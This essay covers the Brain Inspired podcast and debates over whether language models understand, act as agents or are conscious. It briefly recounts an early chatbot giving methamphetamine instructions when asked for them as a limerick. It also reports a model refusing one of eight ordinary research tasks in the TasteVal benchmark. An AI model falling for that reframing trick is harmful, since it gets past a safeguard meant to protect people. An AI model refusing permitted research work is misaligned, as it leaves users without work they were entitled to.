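# Paul Middlebrooks on whether large language models understand or have minds

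## The podcast, its host and the four questions

Paul Middlebrooks is a neuroscientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the host of *Brain Inspired*, a podcast of long interviews with people who study brains, minds and artificial intelligence. He started it in 2018, when large language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, barely existed. He now asks his guests whether these models grasp the meaning of their words, whether they understand anything, whether they are agents and whether they could be conscious. His guests disagree, and their disagreements are easier to follow when the four questions are kept separate.

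### From consciousness to a podcast

Middlebrooks entered the field because he wanted to understand consciousness. He told Andrea Hiott, host of the podcast Love & Philosophy, that it was "the main thing" he had wanted to understand, in the late 2024 episode *Academic dissonance, unexpected paths & process*. He had studied aerospace engineering for two years, switched to molecular biology, and worked as a technician in a laboratory that studied the visual cortex. For his doctorate at the University of Pittsburgh, he joined Marc Sommer's laboratory, which recorded from the brains of monkeys. Most research on consciousness uses human volunteers, who can describe what they experience. Because monkeys cannot do this, Middlebrooks looked for the highest mental function he could study in them and settled on metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. He defended his dissertation, *Neuronal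 correlates of metacognition in primate frontal cortex*, in May 2011.

He then took up smaller questions as a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, where he studied how the brain makes a choice and how it can cancel a movement at the last moment. He looked back on this period with his former supervisor in Brain Inspired's *BI 140 Jeff Schall* (2022). His skills, he told Hiott, were getting "deeper and deeper, but narrower and narrower", and he left academia. Neuroscientists were then starting to use deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, to model the brain. Middlebrooks knew little about it and searched for a podcast on the subject. He found none, so he made the one he wanted to hear. His first guest, Steve Potter, had written about what neuroscience could offer AI.

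In *Brain Inspired*'s description, Middlebrooks tells listeners that the show "is not produced for a general audience", and he lets guests get technical for an hour or more. Its range has widened, and some episodes do not mention AI at all. Recent guests include a control theorist and a philosopher who reads Hegel alongside neuroscience. Marco Facchin appeared in August 2026. In *Marco Facchin explores the ever-shifting landscape of neuroscience theory and philosophy*, Middlebrooks (2026) introduces him as the host of a workshop on alternatives to the computational view, the idea that minds work by processing information.

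By 2024 Middlebrooks was back in research, in Eric Yttri's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, where he studies brain activity in mice that move freely around an enclosure. He wanted, among other things, to find out whether six years of conversations had changed the way he did science. In September of that year, the neuroscience publication The Transmitter agreed to partner with the podcast, promoting it and featuring some of its content, according to the Simons Foundation's *The Transmitter Partners With World Wide Neuro and Brain Inspired* (2024). The foundation owns The Transmitter but leaves its editors independent. The partnership began with a conversation in a conference corridor between Middlebrooks and Anthony Zador, a regular guest on the show.

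### Monkeys that bet on their own decisions

Middlebrooks's doctoral work with monkeys faced a problem that also arises with chatbots, which is how to find out about an inner state when one cannot simply ask. In *Neuronal Correlates of Metacognition in Primate Frontal Cortex*, Middlebrooks and Sommer (2012) had two rhesus monkeys place bets.

Each trial began with the monkey looking at a spot in the middle of a screen. A dim target appeared in one of four places. Between 17 and 67 milliseconds later, white squares appeared in all four, and the shorter the gap, the harder it was to tell where the target had been. After another half second to a second, the monkey chose one of the squares by looking at it. It received no reward and no hint of whether it was right. Two coloured targets then appeared, one for a high bet and the other for a low bet, and the monkey bet by looking at one of them.

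A high bet earned five drops of water if the decision had been right, and no water and a five-second delay if it had been wrong. A low bet earned three drops after a right decision and two after a wrong one. If *p* is the chance that the decision was right, the high bet yields 5*p* drops on average and the low bet yields 2 + *p*. Leaving the delay aside, the high bet is better whenever *p* exceeds one half. A monkey that could tell its right decisions from its wrong ones would therefore earn more water than one that could not.

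Both monkeys could match their bets to their decisions, though imperfectly. On a scale where 0 means random betting and 1 means a perfect match, they scored about 0.57 and 0.45. The match held within each level of difficulty, which suggests they were not just betting high whenever a trial looked easy. The speed of their first eye movement also did not differ in a way that could have served as a cue.

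Meanwhile the researchers recorded single neurons in three regions of the frontal lobe: 87 in the frontal eye field, 112 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 133 in the supplementary eye field. Activity in all three regions varied with the decision and with the bet, as expected, since correct decisions mostly led to high bets. A sharper comparison used only trials on which the monkey chose correctly. It compared high-bet trials with low-bet trials, so that only the monkey's assessment of its decision should differ.

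Between the decision and the bet, none of the 87 neurons in the frontal eye field fired at different rates on these trials. Four of the 112 prefrontal neurons did, about as many as expected by chance. In the supplementary eye field, 20 of 133 did, compared with six expected by chance, and 14 of those 20 fired more before a high bet. The average difference across all the neurons in that region was small, 23.6 spikes a second against 21.3, but it emerged about a fifth of a second after the target appeared, before the monkey had reported anything.

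Until late in the trial, these neurons fired differently before high bets depending on whether the decision behind the bet was right or wrong. If they had only been anticipating a bigger drink, they should have fired alike before all high bets. The location of the effect is less certain than the effect itself, because Middlebrooks and Sommer granted that they had sampled only the rear part of a large prefrontal region and could have missed the relevant cells. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, a later experiment that used magnetic pulses on monkeys' brains, found that a prefrontal area did play a critical part in metacognition.

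Middlebrooks and Sommer did not claim that the monkeys knew that they knew, writing that "self-monitoring does not presuppose self-awareness". They compared metacognition to the internal signals a brain uses to track the body's movements, which apparently every moving animal has. The data support their published wording, but not the looser description Middlebrooks gave Hiott twelve years later, that the neurons differed when the monkey "seemed to be aware of what it was doing". He called this a very dirty version of the thesis.

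The monkeys could not say how confident they were, so the experimenters had to use a wager to find out. A chatbot readily says that it is unsure or that it enjoys poetry, but these reports are hard to interpret because it learned from a huge number of sentences in which people say such things. If its stated confidence rises and falls with its accuracy, it monitors itself in roughly the sense that the monkeys did, but this does not show whether it experiences doubt.

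### How a language model produces text

A large language model is a network of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word or word fragment. An algorithm then adjusts the connections slightly to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. It repeats this over a vast amount of text. Developers usually then train the model further to answer requests helpfully.

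The model writes by running the same forecast on the text so far. Given "A dropped glass breaks because", it might assign high probabilities to "it" and "the" and a very low one to "Tuesday". The program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the forecast until the answer is complete.

Critics often stop at how chatbots are trained. Weiler, in *What ChatGPT understands*, sums up their complaint that chatbots are merely "statistical algorithms trained to predict the next likely word". This describes the training accurately but leaves open what the network has to build inside itself to predict well. The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick studies that question and discussed it with Middlebrooks in Brain Inspired's *BI 163 Ellie Pavlick*. Asking the model can't settle it, because a chatbot that explains why a glass broke hasn't explained why it wrote that explanation. Quanta's *The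 Joy of Why* (2025), introducing an interview with Pavlick, describes language models as black boxes that cannot communicate the reasons for their choices of words.

### Four questions about a broken glass

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why a dropped glass breaks. It correctly replies that glass is brittle, and that the impact concentrates stress at tiny surface flaws, from which cracks spread before the glass can bend.

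Whether the chatbot understands its reply depends on whether its word "glass" is about glasses. Researchers call the connection between words and the things, perceptions and actions they concern *grounding*. A child acquires it by handling glasses, while a model trained only on text can learn the word only from its use alongside other words. In *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI* (Middlebrooks, 2024), Middlebrooks's guest describes a test for grounding, which is to ask what is wrong with making shoelaces out of uncooked spaghetti. A good answer seems to require some acquaintance with spaghetti. An early version of ChatGPT failed the test and GPT-4 passed it, but what this shows is disputed.

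If the system is given a camera and can pick out a glass in a cluttered kitchen, its word "glass" is connected to a real object, but it may still not grasp why glasses break. Understanding, in this sense, means grasping how something works. One way to test it is to ask what would happen if the glass landed on a thick carpet, the cup were steel, or the fall were two centimetres. Someone who had only memorised the explanation would soon get these wrong. Middlebrooks's guests disagree about whether good answers to such questions are enough or whether understanding requires something more.

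Agency is the capacity to act for goals. A system could get every variation right and still do nothing until somebody typed a question. In a transcript from The Transmitter (2025), podcast guest Aran Nayebi uses "agent" broadly, to mean a technology that takes in inputs and "intentionally produces actions". If the chatbot is connected to a robot arm and told to keep glasses away from the edge of the table, it will act for a goal. But that goal came from its owner, so anyone who thinks an agent's goals must be its own will not call it an agent.

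Consciousness means having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the system. Competent action does not establish this, since the arm may catch a falling glass without feeling any alarm. Consciousness also does not require a yes to all the other questions. A cat that pushes a glass off a shelf acts for some purpose and, most people would say, feels something, though it has no word for glass and could not explain a crack in it.

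The robot arm also raises the issue of *embodiment*, the view that thinking depends on having a body that acts in the world. Someone who holds this view may say the original chatbot doesn't understand the word "glass" because it has never handled a glass. They may also doubt that an arm bolted to a table is enough of a body.

### What an interview is evidence of

A long interview is good evidence of what a guest thinks and what reasons the guest can give when questioned. It does not show that the guest is right, and it is unreliable evidence of what the host thinks. In the Zador episode, Middlebrooks asks whether deep learning risks mistaking the map for the territory, a model for the thing it models. Zador calls this a leading question and asks what he has in mind. Middlebrooks answers that people think a transformer, the network design behind most language models, is doing cognition. He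 says that it is still a model, that it is perhaps a lot closer, and that he does not know, which leaves his opinion open to at least two incompatible readings.

When Middlebrooks doesn't challenge a guest, that is not reliable evidence that he agrees. He told Hiott that he mostly wants to highlight his guests' work, and that early critics of the show complained he was not tough enough on them. The episode summaries can also present a guest's view as if it were the show's. On the page for The Transmitter's *Brain Inspired*, the blurb for an interview with the biologist Johannes Jaeger lists what living beings must do to stay alive and adds that artificial intelligence "does not and cannot". This is Jaeger's thesis, but it is printed without quotation marks. The safest sources for Middlebrooks's own views are places where he answers questions himself.

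Even the recordings are selective, since Patreon subscribers have had access to full versions of episodes that other listeners heard only in part. Many episodes also open with clips from later in the conversation. In the opening of one episode, which The Transmitter (2025) published, Middlebrooks says that "no one understands what consciousness is", and music cuts off his guest, Jennifer Prendki, as she begins to say what people can nevertheless agree on.

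The Transmitter warns that its transcripts may contain errors, and the machine-made ones on the podcast's older site do. In the Schall episode, the software turned "saccadic" eye movements, the quick jumps of the eye from one point to another, into "psychotic" ones, and changed Schall's name to "Shaw". The transcript of Brain Inspired's *BI 244 Marco Facchin* has the guest recommending a "radically disunified approach to the mouth", where he almost certainly said "mind".

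## Whether a system trained on text can understand it

In December 2018, four years before ChatGPT, Middlebrooks discussed the limits of AI with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on his podcast Brain Inspired, in the episode *BI 022 Melanie Mitchell*. Six weeks earlier, Mitchell had argued in The New York Times that AI systems did not understand the situations they dealt with, and that larger networks and more data were unlikely to change this. Many of the problems she described have since been resolved, but people still disagree about whether AI systems understand.

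### Mitchell's list, eight years on

Mitchell (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, a reprint of the newspaper article, cited mistakes by AI systems as evidence. Her phone transcribed "bareheaded man" as "bear headed man". Google Translate rendered the pen in "a pig in a pen" as *stylo*, the French word for a writing pen. When researchers pasted a small elephant into a picture of a living room, vision programs misidentified other objects in the room. Programs that played a video game superbly failed when the paddle changed position, and a few stickers could make a car's vision system mistake a stop sign for a yield sign. Mitchell argued that people avoid such mistakes because they have common sense about the world and can adapt their concepts to new situations.

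AI has passed much of this list. A current chatbot has no trouble with the pig, but the video game is harder to score. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the mathematician Steven Strogatz reminded Mitchell of the paddle, and she answered that she did not know how to talk about transfer to new domains when a model has trained on everything. An AI system had recently solved the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős left open, by joining two parts of mathematics in a new way. Mitchell called that creative. She also conceded, having bet against it, that she "never would've dreamed" that training on huge amounts of human language and images could get AI this far.

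Resistance to deliberate tricks is the item AI has least clearly passed. Ellie Pavlick told Middlebrooks on Brain Inspired in 2023 that when ChatGPT first came out, it refused to explain how to make methamphetamine but would do so in a limerick.

None of this settles whether the systems understand. Mitchell's examples counted against understanding because a person who understood would not have made those mistakes. Right answers are evidence of understanding only if the system could not easily have reached them without it, and sometimes it can. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) described how BERT, an early language model from Google, scored close to people on a test of reasoning about arguments. One item gave the argument that felons should be allowed to vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship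 for life. BERT had to choose which statement fits this argument: that stealing a car is a felony, or that it is not. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" helped to predict the right choice. When they changed the items so that these cues no longer worked, BERT did little better than guessing.

Mitchell gave Quanta a similar case. An AI system did well on questions about diagrams in scientific papers, and could still do the task when the researchers withheld the diagrams. She compared it to Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that tapped out the answers to sums. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was reading faces. The horse failed if he could not see the questioner, or if the questioner did not know the answer.

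Mitchell and Krakauer cite a 2022 survey that asked 480 people in natural-language processing, the field that builds language models, whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of these, 51% said yes and 49% said no. Mitchell and Krakauer thought the models of the time lacked the compact causal picture of the world that people rely on. But they left open the possibility that correlations on a vast enough scale might serve the same purpose, and that this might deserve to count as a new, non-human form of understanding.

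Mitchell returned to that thought in 2026, when she described AI as an "alien" intelligence that has learned from human writing but works very differently. A chatbot can write a coherent short story, she said, and then fail in odd ways on questions about it, so it understands along one dimension but not another. A philosopher who spoke at her institute had distinguished 25 types of understanding, and she doubts that any one of them is the real one. She wants better experiments, modelled on research with babies and animals, with proper controls, fresh variations on each question, close study of failures and repetition by independent groups.

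### Form, meaning and the brain

Better experiments will not help if a system trained on text is incapable of understanding. Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language, the words and their patterns, has no way, even in principle, to learn what the words mean. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, defended this view in August 2022 in episode 144 of Brain Inspired. Middlebrooks had paired her with Evelina Fedorenko, who studies the brain's language regions at MIT.

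Bender's best example was the sentence "have that report on my desk by Friday". A reasonable grammar of English gives it 32 analyses. The report might be about the desk, for instance, or its author might be called Friday. Listeners don't notice this because they use what they know about offices and bosses to work out what the speaker intends. They feel that the meaning came from the words, though they supplied much of it themselves. Bender thinks people read a chatbot's text the same way, but there is no speaker's intention to work out. She prefers to call the models text-synthesizing machines.

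One can reply that text also reflects knowledge about offices, so a model could learn which of the 32 readings is normal. Fedorenko made a similar point when she said that people blind from birth know much the same things about colours as sighted people, and know the difference between "glance" and "glare". Language must therefore carry a good deal of information that one might expect to come only from sight.

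Bender objected that some people compare language models to deafblind people, which she finds dehumanizing. She granted that no particular sense is essential, but said that some experience of the world is, including the social world. The evidence fits her position as well as it fits Fedorenko's. Blind people lack sight but have other senses, so the findings show that a person can have a colour concept without sight, but not that they could have one without any experience.

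Fedorenko's main evidence was that brain imaging shows a set of regions that respond selectively to language, and that people with severe language problems can still reason in complex ways. She and others have also compared these regions with language models. They fit a simple formula that converts a model's internal state as it processes a sentence into brain activity, then use the formula to predict how the brain will respond to new sentences. The accuracy of the predictions surprised her. She concluded that the models resemble the brain's language system, which passes a rough version of the meaning to other systems that do the reasoning.

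This weakens the inference from fluent speech to thought, which Fedorenko and Bender both rejected. It doesn't show that language models cannot reason, because an artificial network need not divide its work as the brain does. Fedorenko thought it misguided to expect language alone to produce a system that can think. The mathematics that AI has done since then makes her view look too pessimistic, although today's leading models also learn from images and receive further training. She and Bender disagreed about what the models are good for. Fedorenko thought they might serve as the language part of a larger thinking system. Bender said they capture too little of language even for that, and she saw no value in building a general intelligence.

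### Pavlick: structure first, the world later

Pavlick, who runs a language laboratory at Brown University, used to be sure that grounding was the missing ingredient, but she was unsure by the time of her Brain Inspired interview in March 2023.

Her argument begins with the word "meaning". Anyone who asks whether a model can learn meaning from text is assuming some theory of what meaning is, and philosophers have many theories but haven't agreed on one. A text-only model fails by definition if meaning requires contact with the thing meant, but it may well succeed if meaning lies in how a concept relates to other concepts.

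Pavlick then suggested that people probably get most of their concepts from descriptions. Someone can have the concept of Greece, for example, without having been there or seen a picture of it. This is true, but it doesn't show that text alone is enough, because someone who hears about Greece has already experienced sea, heat and hills and can build the new concept from them. Bender had made much the same point in her own interview, saying that experience of the world gives people a start in language, which they can then use to learn the rest.

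The remaining possibility is that a model could learn from text how concepts are arranged, and somebody could connect that arrangement to the world later. This possibility interests Pavlick most because experiments can test it. Middlebrooks described this order as backwards compared with how people learn.

Colour is a good test case because scientists can measure how similar two colours appear. Abdou and Pavlick (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared the arrangement of colour words in text-trained models with that of the colours in human perception. The two arrangements corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones.

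*Representation in large language models* (2025) describes a later study in which Patel and Pavlick gave a language model sixty examples pairing colour names with the numerical codes computers use for colours. They then tested it on codes from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among the model's top three guesses 34% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. The scoring was strict, so "wine" counted as wrong if the expected answer was "dark red". Because the model might have memorized a table of codes, they also ran the test with the codes systematically swapped while preserving the relations among the colours. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) reports a similar result for space, in which models that had been shown what a few direction words meant on a grid of text characters could apply related words they had not been shown.

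It would be easier to connect a model to the world later if experience without words produced similar concepts. In *Pretraining on Interactions for Learning Grounded Affordance Representations* (Merullo, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2022), Pavlick's group studied this by placing 39 simulated objects one at a time in an empty room and pushing or throwing them. A neural network received still pictures of each object and the changing positions of nine points (the object's centre and the corners of an imaginary box around it). It learned to predict where the points would go next, much as a language model predicts the next word, but it received no language. The researchers then tested whether a very simple classifier could identify from the network's internal state what an object can do, such as roll, slide, bounce or stack.

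The classifier did 4 to 11 percentage points better with this network than with one trained on ordinary video. It could also pick out stackable objects, although the network had never seen anything stacked. Pavlick told Middlebrooks that many concepts emerged without language, though not perfectly.

In one of the paper's own controls, an untrained network that received the positions also beat the video network on every property, so most of the advantage came from the form of the data. A corner of the box around an object bobs up and down when the object rolls but stays level when it slides, so much of the difference was there before the network learned anything. Ebert, Sun and Pavlick (2022), in *Do Trajectories Encode Verb Meaning?*, likewise found that the raw paths of objects already matched some verbs, such as "fall", while training helped to separate "roll" from "slide". In *Comparing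 Trajectory and Vision Modalities for Verb Representation*, Ebert, Sun and Pavlick (2023) found that flat images did about as well as three-dimensional paths at telling verbs apart, although they had expected the images to do worse.

Pavlick also mentioned a vision model that could not tell rabbits from squirrels. She named no paper, but her description fits *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (Merullo, Castricato and colleagues, 2022). The researchers connected a vision network that had learned only by filling in missing patches of pictures to a language model that had learned only from text. They left both unchanged and used captioned pictures to train a single linear map between them. Such a map can do little more than stretch and rotate one network's arrangement of concepts to fit the other's. The language model then wrote captions based on the vision network's output, as converted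 by the map.

The test used about 37,000 pictures of 50 kinds of animal, and a caption counted as correct if it named the right one.

| What the vision network had learned from | Captions naming the right animal |
|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 0.4% |
| Pictures only | 13% |
| Pictures with category labels | 43% |
| Pictures with full captions | 59% |

When a caption named the wrong animal, it usually named a similar one, and on this measure the network trained only on pictures did about as well as the others. So a model trained only on text and a network trained only on pictures had learned roughly compatible arrangements of concepts, as Pavlick's proposal requires. But the match was coarse. It was enough to identify a small furry animal, but the vision network needed words in its training to tell one kind from another reliably. On questions about pictures, the two combined scored 32%,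 worse than the 37% for a language model given no picture, when each had four worked examples.

### Memorizing, in machines and people

Some sceptics think chatbots produce all such results by recalling large amounts of text and making small changes to it. When Pavlick described this view, Middlebrooks replied that some people would say the same of humans, and cited the neuroscientist Uri Hasson's idea of "direct fit" to nature. Hasson's idea is that a brain with enough adjustable connections and experience can fit its responses directly to the world, filling in between the cases it has met, without working out the underlying rules. Middlebrooks summed this up as "just memorizing", which is a little rough, because filling in between cases is more than recall.

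The challenge makes it harder to dismiss language models for memorizing, since people may memorize a lot too, but it doesn't show that people and models memorize in the same way. Pavlick answered that she was certainly not searching through memorized sentences. She expected researchers to find that chatbots mix memory with generalization, and hoped they could work out exactly when a model uses each. Neuroscientists would then have something specific to look for in the brain.

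She guessed that this would take more than five years but less than ten, which puts it between 2028 and 2033, and cheerfully admitted that she had made the number up. It is too early to say she was wrong, but in July 2026 there was still a long way to go. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, was a smallish field and that she didn't think anybody had worked out exactly how to do it right. She hoped that in the next five years this research would show what models can and can't do and what mistakes they are likely to make. Pavlick had much the same goal. She wanted to be able to say with some rigour which problems a model can and can't solve, and had never asked for perfect understanding.

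### Understanding as an ability

Researchers can make the question more precise without waiting for that. In Quanta Magazine's *Will AI Ever Understand Language Like Humans?*, Pavlick predicted that words like "understanding" will break up into many smaller concepts that scientists can define. Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science at Radboud University and Middlebrooks's guest in Brain Inspired's *BI 225 Henk De Regt* (2025), has developed one of these concepts. According to The Transmitter's *Does AI understand what it produces?*, he is looking for a common measure of understanding in people and AI.

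In his 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, de Regt treats understanding as an ability. Scientists understand a theory if they can use it, and one sign of this is that they can see roughly what it implies for a particular case without calculating exactly. Bender could accept that a chatbot has this ability and still deny that its words are about anything. De Regt's approach replaces her question with one that an examiner can mark. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes a similar framework, in which the examiner can vary the questions, the answers and the explanations.

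The theory that a gas consists of tiny moving particles shows how such a test could work. The particles exert pressure by striking the walls of their container, and they move faster when the gas is hotter. Suppose the examiner asks a physicist, a student and a chatbot what happens to the pressure when someone heats a gas in a sealed, rigid flask. The pressure rises because the particles strike the walls harder and more often. But textbooks commonly explain this, so a right answer may come from memory alone.

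The examiner therefore replaces the lid with a piston that slides freely. The gas expands and its pressure stays about the same, so anyone who has only memorized that heat raises pressure will get the question wrong. As a control like the one with the missing diagrams, the examiner then asks about a heated gas without saying whether the lid can move. The right answer is that it depends. A chatbot that confidently answers "it rises" has probably matched the question to a familiar one.

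In a case that few textbooks cover, the examiner makes one wall sticky, so that particles stay where they land, and asks whether the pressure on that wall is at first higher or lower than before. It is lower at first, because a sticky wall only stops each particle, while an ordinary wall stops it and sends it back. A chatbot that gives this answer and reason, and can do the same for other unfamiliar cases, has the ability that de Regt looks for in a physicist.

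## Whether something that is not alive can be an agent or conscious

In Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), the biologist Johannes Jaeger argued that every existing AI system depends on people to choose the problems it works on, and that even a bacterium does not. When an examiner asks a chatbot about a sticky wall, for example, the examiner has chosen the question and the chatbot only has to answer it.

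### From staying alive to agency

Jaeger's argument runs in five steps.

1. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself. A candle flame just burns up its fuel, but a cell uses the energy and material it takes in to remake its own parts, and it dies if it stops.
2. Things therefore matter to it. Sugar is good for a bacterium because it helps the bacterium stay in existence, and a toxin is bad for it. Nothing is good or bad for an object that lasts without doing any work.
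3. An organism therefore has to judge what is relevant before it has a defined problem to solve. Jaeger calls this ability *relevance realization*.
4. Algorithms work on problems that somebody has already defined. People supply the goal, the data and the measure of success, so a machine's values come from outside.
5. So AI "agents" are not agents. They are programs that work through a list of tasks, whereas the goals of a living agent arise from its need to stay alive.

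Jaeger explains relevance realization using a distinction between small and large worlds that the statistician Leonard Savage drew in the 1950s. Chess is a small world because its rules determine which moves are legal in any position, even though the number of possible games is astronomical. An animal in a forest lives in a large world, where nobody has listed its options and the clues are scarce and ambiguous. It has to work out what deserves attention before it can solve anything. Evolution has equipped bacteria to tell good from bad, though Jaeger does not claim that they think about it.

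Jaeger's earlier paper, *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), argues that making a model bigger would not give it the same ability, because the architecture of AI is "too flat". He told Middlebrooks that a computer keeps its rules separate from the data they act on. A program can rewrite some of its rules, but only by following other rules that stay fixed. In a cell, the processes construct one another, so the rules change as the cell operates.

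But the molecules in a cell also obey chemical laws that never change, and it is not obvious why fixed rules at the lowest level should prevent agency in a computer but not in a cell. Jaeger regards the laws of physics as very good maps that never capture a living thing completely. They don't capture a computer completely either, since it is a physical object as well as a program.

Another difficulty is where values come from. Evolution gave the bacterium its preference for sugar, much as training gives a chatbot its tendency to be helpful. Jaeger can answer that the preference for sugar serves the bacterium, while the chatbot's helpfulness serves its users. This is a real difference, but it concerns who benefits from a goal rather than where the goal came from.

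### The cyborg myth

Jaeger accepts that people will probably build sentient machines one day. He thinks such machines would have to maintain and manufacture themselves, and he would count them as alive. He rejects the idea that a person could swap body and brain for machine parts, piece by piece, and remain the same conscious person. In *The Cyborg Myth*, he argues that this idea underlies hopes of extending human life, possibly forever. He first presented the text in February 2026 at a symposium in Vienna, where many other talks were about neural implants.

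The argument he attacks goes back to the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers. In it, a surgeon replaces one of your neurons with a device that does the same job, and you notice nothing. The surgeon continues until your whole brain is artificial. If you were conscious throughout, consciousness does not depend on living cells. People often compare this to the ship of Theseus, which stays the same ship while its owners replace it plank by plank.

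Jaeger replies that nobody can list everything a neuron does, as they could for a plank. A neuron's contribution depends on its surroundings and history, and it may do something new later. It is also a living cell that repairs itself, which today's devices can't do. Each replacement would also take time, and nobody knows whether consciousness would continue through the interruptions.

Middlebrooks objected that a person with a prosthetic hand is still the same person, and would presumably survive the replacement of one neuron, or a thousand. Jaeger agreed, since brains have a lot of redundancy, but he was "pretty sure" the process would fail at some point, and said only an experiment could show where.

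This weakens Jaeger's objection, because if a brain can lose some neurons without harm, a replacement need not reproduce everything a neuron does. It has to reproduce whatever matters for the mind, and nobody knows how much that is. Jaeger has shown that supporters of the argument assume a successful replacement is possible. He has not shown that it is impossible, and he told Middlebrooks that he was not claiming it was.

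### Agents by another definition

Aran Nayebi, who runs a lab in Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department, uses the word "agent" for the systems that Jaeger excludes. He gave his reason in *Aran Nayebi discusses a NeuroAI update to the Turing test*, when Middlebrooks (2025) asked why AI needs safety planning in advance, given that people learned to build bridges by trial and error. Nayebi answered that earlier technology was passive, while AI acts intentionally. For safety planning, it doesn't matter whether a system's goals are its own, because a program that pursues a harmful goal can do the same damage whoever gave it the goal.

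Nayebi and Jaeger agree on more than their vocabulary suggests. Nayebi points out that real environments lack the well-defined reward of chess and Go, which is close to Jaeger's contrast between small and large worlds. Nayebi wants to build agents that perceive, predict, plan and move, guided by intrinsic goals like those that hunger and pain give an animal. When Middlebrooks asked where such goals come from, Nayebi said it was unclear. He mentioned research showing that zebrafish become passive when their efforts are futile and that cells other than neurons compute this response. He hopes to work out what these drives are and give machines something similar. By Jaeger's standard, a drive that an engineer installs would still be the engineer's, unless the machine also had to keep itself in existence.

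Nayebi also wants a stricter way to compare machines with brains. In Alan Turing's test, a computer only has to pass for a person. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025), which Nayebi co-wrote, adds the requirement that a brain model's internal representations also match the brain's. Nayebi uses "representation" to mean the pattern of activity across a population of neurons or artificial units.

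Two brains respond differently even to the same picture, so a model passes if it differs from a brain no more than one brain differs from another. Nayebi described how this test changed the results on a standard set of recordings from animals looking at pictures. Vision models had seemed to explain only 50% or 60% of the activity that a model could explain, but that calculation allowed for the randomness in each neuron's responses and not for differences between animals. When the researchers used the match between one animal and another as the ceiling, the figure was about 90%. Nayebi concluded that the models had little left to gain on those recordings, not that they had solved vision.

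Middlebrooks asked whether anyone could pass the test by choosing an easy measure. Nayebi agreed this was possible and said scientists would have to argue about which measures matter, as they already do. The test cannot settle Nayebi's disagreement with Jaeger, because a model could closely match a brain's activity without maintaining itself, and a system that worked nothing like a brain could fail the test and still pursue goals.

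### Choosing what to try next

Research is a good place to test Jaeger's claim about algorithms, because researchers have to choose the few experiments worth running from countless possible ones. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models make this choice on eight open-ended tasks from AI research.

Each task came with a goal and a score to improve. The model under test described experiments in words. A second AI system, the same one in every run, wrote the code and reported the results, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one powerful chip. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked under the same limits, and the best human attempt on each task was the standard for comparison. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model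 was twice as efficient.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. It refused one of the eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn left that task out of its average. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. That pace is hard to reconcile with Jaeger's remark in July 2026 that models had lately been "plateauing".

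The obvious reply is that people set the tasks and decided what would count as success. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge this. They count picking worthwhile problems as part of research taste, but they did not measure it. They came closer to measuring it by hiding the scoring method on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance, and the experts had not faced this harder version. In almost every run, the models made up their own tests. Opus 5.0 often guessed what the hidden data would look like and found public data to match. It worked out for itself what success would mean, which is part of defining a problem.

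In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied something closer to the choice of problems. They gave models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and measured how often the models preferred the same one as experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 did so 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance and an estimated 77% agreement among people. Models are evidently weaker at this than at choosing experiments.

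Jaeger also told Middlebrooks that AI cannot create conceptually new knowledge. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a component new to the research literature. But they found none among the experts' submissions either, so the tasks probably did not require one. AI's solution to the unit distance problem, which Mitchell called creative, is better evidence, and it counts against Jaeger's claim.

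His claim about algorithms could mean that they cannot pick out what matters in an open situation. TasteVal is evidence against that, because nobody had listed the possible experiments, whereas the rules of chess fix the possible moves. His claim could also mean that nothing matters *to* an algorithm. That may well be true, since Opus 5.5 had nothing to lose when an experiment failed, and no score could show otherwise. It would be a reason not to hold an AI system responsible for its decisions, as Jaeger argues, but it would not give us grounds to expect bad decisions.

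### Brains, loops and living cells

A system could pursue goals for years without experiencing anything. Jaan Aru, a neuroscientist at the University of Tartu in Estonia, put the probability that large language models are conscious at "near zero" in Brain Inspired's *BI 231 Jaan Aru* (2026). He admitted exaggerating a little because he thinks everyone else exaggerates in the other direction.

Part of his case concerns the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Every area of the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, exchanges signals with the thalamus through circuits called thalamocortical loops. Neuroscientists long thought of the thalamus as a relay station, but Aru compares it to a conductor who keeps the rest of the brain together.

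The loops run through large cells in the cortex that have two main parts. One part receives signals from the outside world, and the other receives signals that the brain generates itself, such as expectations. According to a theory that Aru helped develop, a mammal is conscious when the two parts work together. In experiments, various anaesthetics disconnected the two parts. The cells could still fire, but the internal signals no longer influenced them. The thalamus may control whether the parts are connected.

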